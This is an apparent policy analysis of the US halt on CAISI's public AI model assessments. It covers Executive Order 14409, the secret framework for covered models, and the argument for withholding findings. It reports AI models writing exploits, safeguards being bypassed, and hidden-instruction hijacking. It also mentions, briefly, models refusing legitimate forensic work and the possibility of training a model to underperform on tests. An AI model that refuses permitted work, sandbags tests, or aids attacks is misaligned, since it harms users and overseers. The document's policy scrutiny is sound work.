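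RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is more alarming. It describes conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and it concludes that models could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. The laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because accurate instructions are not enough if a beginner can't carry them out.

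None of these studies tested Mythos. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic believes that models of Mythos's class can give biological guidance beyond what people can usually find online, and it placed biology behind Fable 5's filters for that reason. The evidence for the biological part of the reported rationale is weaker because it rests on the developer's judgment, while Mozilla's fixes and UK AISI's tests also support Anthropic's hacking claims. An official might still act on the biological concern, since a successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

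### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Anthropic can filter requests to its own models or cut off a user, but no developer can do that once people are running a downloaded open-weight model themselves. Restrictions or secrecy can therefore keep a capability from attackers only for about as long as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on individual hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A full run of the network simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Opus model.

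In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months, and GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general capability. The July and October cyber estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap widened.

Six to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview would be October or early November 2026. That is only a rough guide, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend, and UK AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. The results for Kimi K3, whose developer had announced that it would release the weights at the end of July, are mixed. It completed the 32-step attack once, less than four months after UK AISI reported three complete runs by Mythos Preview, but it remained well behind the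 strongest closed models in the Chrome exploit test.

Safeguards on open-weight models offer limited protection. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the tasks probably matters, since GLM-5.2 often refused openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in those tests, though CAISI scored the responses only for compliance and detail, not accuracy.

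Defenders may have little time to act before attackers exploit a flaw. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox, for example, become public before the update containing them reaches users. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

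## Classified testing under the June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and one week before the *Journal* reported the halt. The release of Mythos partly motivated the order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Only section 3, about 300 words long, deals with testing frontier models.

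### Who builds the tests

Section 3 of the order makes three departments jointly responsible for the "classified benchmarking process" that measures AI models' cyber capabilities. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a separate body from CAISI). They had 60 days, until August 1.

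The three departments have to consult the White House chief of staff (acting through National Cyber Director Cairncross), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST). CAISI is part of NIST, so its views could reach the departments that way, but they don't have to follow the advice. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) blurs NIST's advisory role by listing it among the bodies with 60 days to establish the process. The Brennan Center correctly describes Commerce's role as consultative. It also doubts that the lead departments can do the job, since CISA has lost a third of its staff and the Treasury knows mainly about threats to banks.

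The tests cover only cyber capabilities. Section 3 does not mention biological weapons, although the *Journal* reported that fear of them was part of the concern. An official who wanted CAISI to withhold findings about biology could not argue that a new classified process would take over that work.

### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The order calls a model above a certain level of cyber capability a "covered frontier model" but doesn't define that level. The NSA director sets it through the benchmarking process and must consult Cairncross, the science adviser, the director of CISA and officials from the Defense Department. Commerce and NIST have a right to be consulted on how the tests work but not on the threshold.

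Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold. Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) take it to also include deciding which models meet the threshold. The drafters probably meant this, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

A designation can widen access to a model as well as delay it. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools. These include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

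The departments are to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate or which researchers qualify, and it does not mention the public. The clause would allow an agency to give its full results to a developer and nothing to anyone else, but it would not prevent the government from declassifying a summary.

### What the 30 days are

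The order's 30-day government review period does not end at a model's public release, but news reports often say it does. O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order* says the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release", though it makes clear that participation is voluntary. The Brennan Center makes the same mistake when it calls the 30 days the maximum time for testing before developers can release models broadly.

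Under the order, developers "would be able to" give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the period correctly.

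The review isn't compulsory either. Section 3 calls the framework voluntary, and its last clause rules out reading the section as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The clause only prevents section 3 from being the legal basis for such requirements, so Defense One overstates the clause when it reports that the order forbids agencies to impose them. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

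This is why critics doubt that developers are really free to refuse. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) asserts that the executive branch is "now choosing which companies can release their products". The order gives it no such power. The Brennan Center argues more carefully that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know they might face legal and financial retaliation. This worry about how officials might behave is reasonable, and the wording of section 3 can't settle it.

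### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer plans to give a new closed model to a group of banks, hospitals and security companies on March 1, 2027, and to release it to the public on April 15.

While the model is still in development, the developer can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model. If it falls below the secret threshold, the process ends. If it is above the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before March 1, so from January 30 at the earliest. During this time the two sides can agree on which banks, hospitals and security companies will be trusted partners. The partners get the model on March 1, and the public gets it 45 days later, up to 75 days after the government first had access.

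If government testers discover on February 20 that the model can break into power companies' networks, they can warn the developer, who may fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. The order gives the testers no right to more time if they haven't finished by March 1. It also doesn't require anyone to announce that the model was tested, that it crossed the threshold or that the testers objected.

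The order's 30-day period applies to models that are already covered, but the government presumably has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and it is unclear whether that testing counts toward the 30 days. It is also unclear when the period would end for a developer that releases a model directly to the public, without any trusted partners.

### The May draft

In early May, some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Cairncross's office was working on a separate plan to require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. The signed order includes the early-access idea but not the Pentagon testing requirement.

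By the third week of May, a draft order was ready for Trump to sign. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) describes it as a voluntary arrangement that would have given the government 90 days with new models before their public release. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, while ONCD, CISA and NIST would have helped define which models were covered. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that it was meant to allow more thorough testing, and that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies.

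Trump postponed the order on May 21, hours before the White House was due to announce the signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and was concerned about the industry's ability to compete with China. David Sacks, who had left as White House AI czar in March, reportedly helped persuade him to postpone it and dropped his opposition when the 90 days became 30.

The signed version also specifies that the Commerce Secretary will act "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", CAISI's parent agency. Defense One did not find those words in the earlier draft that Politico had posted. NIST already had a part in the draft that CyberScoop described, but the new wording routes Commerce's advice through it.

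The endpoint of the period may also have changed. CyberScoop said the draft's 90 days ended at public release, whereas the signed order's 30 days end at release to trusted partners. But reporters also loosely described the signed order's period as ending at public release, so the draft may already have specified release to trusted partners.

Both versions of the order included classified testing by the NSA. Trump's objections therefore seem to have shortened the time the government would have a model without changing how secretly it would work.

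### Whether the order required the halt

The order does not mention CAISI, and nothing in it indicates that CAISI's public reports were about to end. It does not cancel CAISI's agreements with developers, reserve testing for the three lead departments or direct any agency to stop publishing.

According to Gizmodo's account of the *Journal* story, officials told CAISI to pause its reports while they implemented the order. The three passages in the order that might seem to support a pause don't require one.

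The word "classified" applies to the new benchmarking process. CAISI's published assessments came from unclassified evaluations, some of them on benchmarks that anyone can download, and classifying the new tests does not make those results secret. The "as appropriate" clause likewise covers assessments from the new process. The order also allows for nondisclosure requirements, but these are conditions on the access that developers give the government under the voluntary framework. CAISI had tested Chinese open-weight models without any such access and American models under earlier agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, so CAISI had no promise of publication under them.

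The administrative case for a pause is stronger. The agencies had not yet decided which kinds of results to classify, and CAISI could not take back a report once it was public. Officials might reasonably have wanted to wait until August 1 before publishing more figures on American models' hacking ability. White House officials can also tell a unit of the executive branch to hold its reports without a clause in an executive order. The halt is therefore compatible with the order, but it was a separate decision.

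Later events weaken this case too. CAISI and UK AISI published new figures on American models' hacking performance on July 23, nine days before the deadline. On August 3 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A pause tied to the framework should have ended then. Officials could reply that the classified tests might not have been finished. They could also reply that the order tells them to "develop and maintain" the tests, which has no end date, but a pause "pending implementation" would then be indefinite.

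CAISI has since moved closer to the White House, though the order has not changed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials of the renamed unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### What is known of the August framework

The voluntary framework is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026, according to an index the government prepared for a lawsuit, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went over the finished version with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and Nvidia staff also took part.

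What outsiders know about its terms comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters after that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detail. According to its sources, the framework:

- defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk";
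- limits employees' access to a model during the review, and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it;
- gives the review to officials from several parts of the administration instead of a single office.

At the meeting, officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems testers find.

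The reported definition differs from the order in two ways. The order's threshold depends on cyber capabilities, while the definition's "national security risks" could include biological weapons and much else. The order also doesn't distinguish between closed and open models, while the framework excludes open models and reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release.

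That exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Developers lose control of open-weight models once people download them, so testing before release matters more for those models, at least when they are capable enough to be dangerous.

There were other reasons to exclude open models. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, Cairncross said at the Black Hat conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that traditional regulation would "strangle" the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. A voluntary American process would have done little about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers had no obvious reason to join it. The exclusion might not last, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported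 a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

CAISI's assessments since June are also consistent with the exclusion, since all of them covered Chinese open-weight models, which fall outside the framework. Officials may have intended to test closed American models in secret and assess foreign open ones in public, but no one in the government has said so.

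### Why the framework remained secret

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, and many observers therefore expected to read the framework in August. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal reported two defenses of the secrecy: that it served national security and that the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the site that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

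Chilson's distinction is sound. Someone who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and fall below the threshold. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long the government keeps a model or how a company applies to join.

Secrecy also hurts the program itself. Companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Officials had nonetheless told AI firms about plans for a public event later in August to promote the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that smaller and open-source developers were largely missing from the briefings, so only the biggest companies knew the rules.

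Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. A day later, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

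Protect Democracy had already sued for the text on September 1. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first documents the group received totaled 132 pages, almost all blacked out. After the September agreement, the government identified 30 more records, totaling 60 pages. On October 30 it withheld all of them in full, including the framework.

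By then, the government's reasons had changed. For the framework, it now cited, among other grounds, the Freedom of Information Act exemption for properly classified information, and it warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, the White House official had defended withholding the framework as though it were unclassified. Either someone classified the document later or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny, which relies on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November, when the framework was still secret.

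The index lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were running part of the process while they were still writing its rules. The government also withheld the draft executive order it cited as the framework's legal authority, which is dated May 24, three days after Trump's postponement.

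### Proposals for outside checks

In the Federation of American Scientists paper, published on October 9, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, nobody outside the process can catch it. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so no one can check whether a company that got early access deserved it.

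To address the first problem, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers are nonprofit or university-run institutions that do long-term work for government agencies. Liu suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

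To address the second problem, Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A regional hospital network, for example, could then check whether it qualifies.

The proposal for NIST would do more for the public, because anyone could read the criteria and compare them with the government's choices if those became known. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the research centers, so they would be independent of AI companies but not of the department. They could catch an error in the tests, but their findings would presumably be classified too. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. Time could be the bigger problem if the assessors had to fit their work into the same 30 days.

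## The argument for withholding assessments, premise by premise

No official has published the full argument for withholding CAISI's assessments. This section reconstructs it as a capable defender of the halt would make it, so that readers can judge whether there is a good security reason for the halt.

The closest evidence of official thinking comes from two conferences after the halt, where National Cyber Director Cairncross spoke about AI security. His reported remarks show his general approach to such questions, but they don't mention CAISI's assessments or explain the June instruction.

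### Cairncross's public remarks

At the Black Hat conference on August 4, Cairncross called for "a flexible, adaptable structure that enables information sharing between industry and government", CyberScoop reports. He wanted companies and agencies to establish connections before a breach so they could respond quickly. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, gave the example of Gold Eagle, an AI-assisted clearinghouse for reporting and disclosing software vulnerabilities. Cairncross did not describe any role for the public in this sharing.

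He stated the aim more explicitly on September 10, at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit. CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* quotes him as saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". He said that handling AI responsibly meant keeping it out of adversaries' hands. Earlier that week, American security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of trying to illegally distill American models, that is, to train their own models on the American models' outputs.

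These remarks suggest a strategy of getting AI to defenders, keeping it from adversaries and using the time gained to repair weak systems. Withholding CAISI's findings could serve that strategy, but buying time can justify keeping a finding secret only until defenders have acted on it or adversaries have caught up.

Cairncross also said that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" in finding vulnerabilities and writing code. In his view, it had exposed weaknesses that organizations had neglected for decades. If so, much of the protection depends on a great many organizations fixing ordinary faults, and most of them will never get a confidential briefing. His view fits better with telling people how fast hacking tools are improving than with withholding the assessments.

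### Information hazards

A report can be correct in every detail and still be dangerous to publish, though critics of the halt often treat accurate information as harmless by default. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

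Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can do harm, and three of them apply to model assessments. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, learning that a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to try to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that is already known. An adversary has to search among many ways to do harm for the best one, and pointing out a few promising ones shortens that search.

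In an assessment, the exact wording of a successful jailbreak would be a data hazard. The news that a model can write working exploits for Chrome could be an idea hazard, because it would encourage others to aim for the same ability. A ranking of models by hacking skill could be an attention hazard even if every score were already public.

Bostrom's categories show only that a hazard is possible. He wrote that his paper did not try to determine how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

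### The argument in five steps

A defender of the halt could argue as follows:

1. Frontier models can give serious help to attackers.
2. Adversaries can learn from public assessments which models to seek, steal or copy, and which safeguards are weak.
3. They could not learn the same things from what is already public.
4. The resulting harm outweighs the value of the assessments to defenders, buyers and researchers.
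5. Withholding whole reports works better than editing or delaying them.

The argument works only if all five claims are true. Someone who accepted all of them except the claim about editing and delay would still want some secrecy, but would not stop the reports altogether.

### From dangerous models to dangerous reports

The claim that frontier models can help attackers is well supported for hacking. Mythos Preview's exploits and the Hugging Face break-in are hard to dismiss, although skeptics can point out that much of the testing involved networks without active defenders. They can also point out that novices with AI did no better than others in a biology laboratory. But officials do not need to be certain of an attack before they take precautions.

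It is harder to show that publishing a report on a dangerous model is itself dangerous. Nobody can build an exploit from a table of scores. A reader who learns that Mythos Preview did best on a test of Chrome exploits still needs access to the model, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. Defenders of the halt have to show that a report would help someone get hold of a dangerous model or misuse one they already have.

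Published rankings might help someone choose which model to steal. A foreign intelligence service has a limited number of skilled people and might use CAISI's rankings to decide which company to break into. A Chinese developer might use them to choose which American model to distill. But developers already advertise their best models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview itself, along with the number of exploits the model had built. Any organization able to steal a frontier model can read the announcement, and it can probably test the models on sale for itself. A petty criminal might learn more from a government ranking of closed models, but has no realistic way to steal the top one.

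The defender can reply that CAISI's results are more detailed than an advertisement, and might show that a model is unexceptional overall but unusually good at attacking one kind of system, a strength its developer had no reason to publicize. CAISI also tests models that their developers have not yet announced. Both points are reasonable, but the one about unannounced models is stronger.

Weak safeguards are a more serious worry, because anyone with an account can try to exploit them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, writes that the White House reportedly changed its approach to frontier models in June because unauthorized people had gained access to restricted models and users could, in limited cases, get around the safeguards of public ones. Ferren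 is explaining the restrictions on Anthropic's models, not the halt at CAISI, but the same officials might well have been reluctant to let a government website describe which safeguards fail.

The more specific a report is about how safeguards failed, the more it would add to this danger. "The safeguards failed in 8% of attempts" would barely help an attacker. A description of the kind of request that succeeded would help more, and the text of the request would help more still. The argument supports withholding the text and perhaps the description, but CAISI's published reports consist largely of scores.

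### What others still publish

If attackers can get the same information elsewhere, withholding CAISI's version achieves little. After June, they had plenty of other sources. Anthropic had described in detail how its researchers got Mythos Preview to find flaws, and OpenAI published an account of how its models broke into Hugging Face. Epoch AI's October report on GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits lists a freely available tool, a target and a price, which is more practical help than most of CAISI's tables would provide.

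Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own scores for Mythos Preview and kept issuing reports on cyber capabilities after the American halt. In October it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The British government works closely with American intelligence agencies and presumably has similar worries about hackers. Its publications are evidence that a security-minded government can release assessments without obvious disaster, though they don't prove that Britain is right about what is safe to publish.

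NIST also kept grading models. On July 27 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform with exclusive data for measuring models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The administration evidently did not object in general to the agency measuring what AI can do.

A defender of the halt can fairly reply that CAISI's access to unreleased models and classified information lets it see things others can't, so its findings might be new even in a field crowded with testers. Such findings may also have become rarer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that the two companies would not let Britain's institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If this continues, CAISI could be the only public body in the United States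 or Britain that regularly tests leading American models before release.

But this reply makes the next step of the argument harder to support. The more CAISI knows that nobody else does, the more defenders, buyers and researchers lose when it doesn't publish. Supporters of the halt can't claim that the reports give attackers information they couldn't get elsewhere but are nearly worthless to everyone else, unless mainly attackers can use that information.

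### The value of publishing

Senator Budd's letter of June 26 is the fullest objection to the halt by a member of the president's party. Budd argued that open findings help future researchers and strengthen the field of AI testing, in which developers already work with outside groups. He also wrote that CAISI's results on DeepSeek helped researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. His argument is awkward for the administration because it is largely about competition with China, which the administration also gives as a reason for its AI policy.

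Budd accepted much of the security case. He named three dangers: foreign theft of American technology, malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and corruption of the data used to train it. Secrecy might help against theft. But a company needs to know which models are easy to hijack with hidden instructions before it connects one to its email, and CAISI's published tests measured that. Hidden instructions and corrupted training data are therefore at least as much a reason to inform buyers as to keep findings from attackers.

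In his letter, Budd asks only that the administration allow publication "to the extent possible", with CAISI and the NSA working together. An official could satisfy this request by removing sensitive details. It is more modest than the demand for full publication suggested by the press release's headline, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd also wrote that the June executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not specify who makes that decision.

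Businesses can use the kind of results CAISI publishes. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, gives an example. When CAISI asked one DeepSeek model to help with cybercrime, such as taking over webcams or running romance scams, it never refused, while similar American models almost always did. A company planning to build a customer service agent on the DeepSeek model would want to know this. CNAS wants the government to build the evidence that officials and businesses need to manage the risks of Chinese models.

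Defenders also need to know when a model refuses too much. Senators made this point in August in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too often to be of much use for forensic work. A public test of how leading models handle legitimate security tasks could help a company choose its tools before an emergency. The senators also warned that buyers may turn to Chinese models if they think American ones are subject to a "black-box" government process. They were writing about sudden restrictions on access, so their warning applies to unpublished assessments only by analogy.

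Ferren argues more broadly for openness, pointing out that transparency has long been a founding principle of information security. Open-source software and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, make systems stronger even though they also expose weaknesses. He wants the federal government to set benchmarks for AI security tools so that customers can check sellers' claims. But the analogy with bug bounties is limited, because a developer can usually fix a reported software flaw with an update, while there may be no quick fix for a model that is very good at hacking.

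The Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where the federal road safety agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison shows what buyers lose when results are secret, but it doesn't account for adversaries. A poor safeguard rating might help someone choose a model to misuse, whereas a poor crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

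Publication also gives CAISI some influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with CAISI's work who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research. But no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings. CAISI seems to have tested one model days before the model went offline, with little apparent effect on the decision. CAISI can't compel anyone to act, but it can embarrass a company by publishing its results, an option it loses when they stay inside the government.

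Supporters of the halt could answer most of this by pointing to private channels. CAISI can tell a developer about a flaw without publishing it, and the government can warn banks and power companies directly. Cairncross described roughly this arrangement at Black Hat. It would preserve much of the assessments' value for large, well-connected organizations while carrying much less risk than publication would.

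Private channels do less for everyone else. A small hospital is unlikely to be briefed, a university researcher can't build on a result she has never seen, and a customer who isn't briefed has to rely on the developer's claims. Private channels also make mistakes harder to catch. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in its lawsuit over the August framework, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable errors. She was talking about the rules for reviewing models, which are easier to publish safely than the results, but her point about errors applies to results too. The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities was possible only because both sides had published their figures.

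Neither side has measured the harm or the benefit of publishing, so weighing them is a matter of judgment. For aggregate scores of models already on sale, the benefit looks clearly larger. The case for withholding gets stronger as the findings become more specific and easier to act on.

### Editing and delay as alternatives

Even if some findings are too dangerous to publish, CAISI could remove them and release the rest. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3, for example, gave the leading American models' average progress in the simulated attack without naming the models. TechInformed could use those figures to report how far the American models were ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but a reader could not learn which one to steal. There is no evidence that the testers left out the names for security reasons, but the omission has the same effect whatever the reason.

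CAISI could also publish the results while keeping its test questions secret, as it already does with PortBench. Even some critics of the administration's secrecy, such as Neil Chilson, have accepted this sort of arrangement.

Delaying publication would suit findings that become less dangerous with time. In software security, researchers commonly tell a developer about a flaw and give them time to fix it before publishing. Bostrom observes that in military research it may be infeasible to keep secret more than about one generation of technology beyond the enemy's level. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of leading closed ones within roughly four to seven months, after which withholding findings about the older closed model protects very little.

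If CAISI had tested Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it on April 7 and then held the report for seven months, the report would have come out in early November. Researchers and Congress could still have learned from it, but buyers would have gained less because developers replace their models so quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.6 in February and had reached Opus 4.8 by June. A long delay therefore makes a report less useful, but it is still better than never publishing.

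A careful defender would answer these proposals by saying that editing is difficult, because CAISI is a small unit and a detail that looks harmless now may matter when someone combines it with another report. The defender would add that officials can always release a withheld report later but can't undo publication.

The defender's second, better answer is that withholding information selectively can itself reveal something. If CAISI normally published a report on every leading model and then skipped one, a foreign government might guess that the missing model was exceptional. Redacting one paragraph would likewise show where to look. Publishing nothing about any American model avoids such clues.

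The third is that delay invites political interference. Officials who can hold a report for seven months can also quietly change it. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. This is a strange argument for withholding everything, because that gives officials even more control. But it shows that a delay needs some protection against tampering.

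Fixed rules would meet most of these concerns. CAISI could publish every report after the same interval, so that silence about a particular model wouldn't hint at what it had found. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each report on the day it was completed, as Anthropic did for unpatched vulnerabilities, so that anyone could later check that nobody had changed the report before its release. If part of a report had to stay secret, CAISI could publish separate fingerprints for the public part and the secret appendix.

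The weakest part of the argument is the claim that only complete withholding is acceptable. Since June, CAISI has published reports that include American models' hacking scores, sometimes naming the models. If partial publication were unacceptable in principle, the government should not have published those reports either.

### Withholding and classification

Withholding a report is different from classifying it. An official with authority over CAISI can withhold a report simply by telling the center not to publish it, without identifying any damage that publication would do, setting an end date or following a particular procedure. Gizmodo describes an instruction like this, to pause public reports. Nothing in the reporting indicates that anyone classified the reports themselves.

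Classification has formal requirements. The modern rules date from Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009 and which both Trump's first administration and Biden's kept. Under that order, an official with classification authority may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- the official who makes the decision has the authority to do so;
- the government owns, produced or controls the information;
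- the information falls into one of eight categories;
- its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

Some of CAISI's findings could plausibly meet this test. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. It would be easy to argue that a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen qualifies, and very hard to argue that an average score on a public mathematics benchmark does.

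The order also lets an official classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not, and if that connection meets the usual standard for classification. A defender of the halt could cite this rule to argue that a ranking is more sensitive than the scores in it. But the official would have to explain what the additional connection was and what damage revealing it could do.

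The rules also bar officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they should leave it unclassified. When they do classify something, they have to set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and in most cases no later than 25 years. Anyone authorized to hold the information can challenge its classification.

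A simple instruction not to publish avoids all these checks. In some respects it is milder than classification. For example, CAISI's staff can discuss unclassified results with colleagues who have no security clearance, and officials can lift the instruction with a phone call. But it also means that nobody had to write down why publication would be dangerous. If officials had classified particular findings, there would be a record of which ones and why, even if the public could not read it.

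Unclassified reports can be requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government has several grounds for refusing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the letter and index in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, the government relied on exemptions for classified information, confidential business information and internal deliberations for the records on the August framework, and also cited a 2015 law on sharing information about cybersecurity. An agency could try any of these except the classification exemption on an unclassified CAISI report, particularly if a developer had supplied the model in confidence.

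Officials used the language of classification loosely in the same letter, which warns of "grave damage" to national security. The 2009 order sets "serious damage" as the standard for Secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" as the standard for Top Secret. The letter's phrase matches neither, so the public can't tell from it how sensitive the government thinks the framework is.

### A report on a downloadable Chinese model

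Kimi K3 is the best real test of the argument. Moonshot AI released it on July 16 and planned to make its weights available by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI, which published their assessment on July 23. Four days before the weights were due, would-be attackers could learn that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model. They could also learn that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", a passage Khanna quoted to Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

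The argument for withholding applies to the government's report on Kimi K3, which identifies a capable tool and notes that its safeguards are weak. In one way this report is worse than one on Mythos Preview, because readers could soon download Kimi K3 and use it without supervision. To be consistent, anyone who defends the halt should have wanted to stop the Kimi K3 report.

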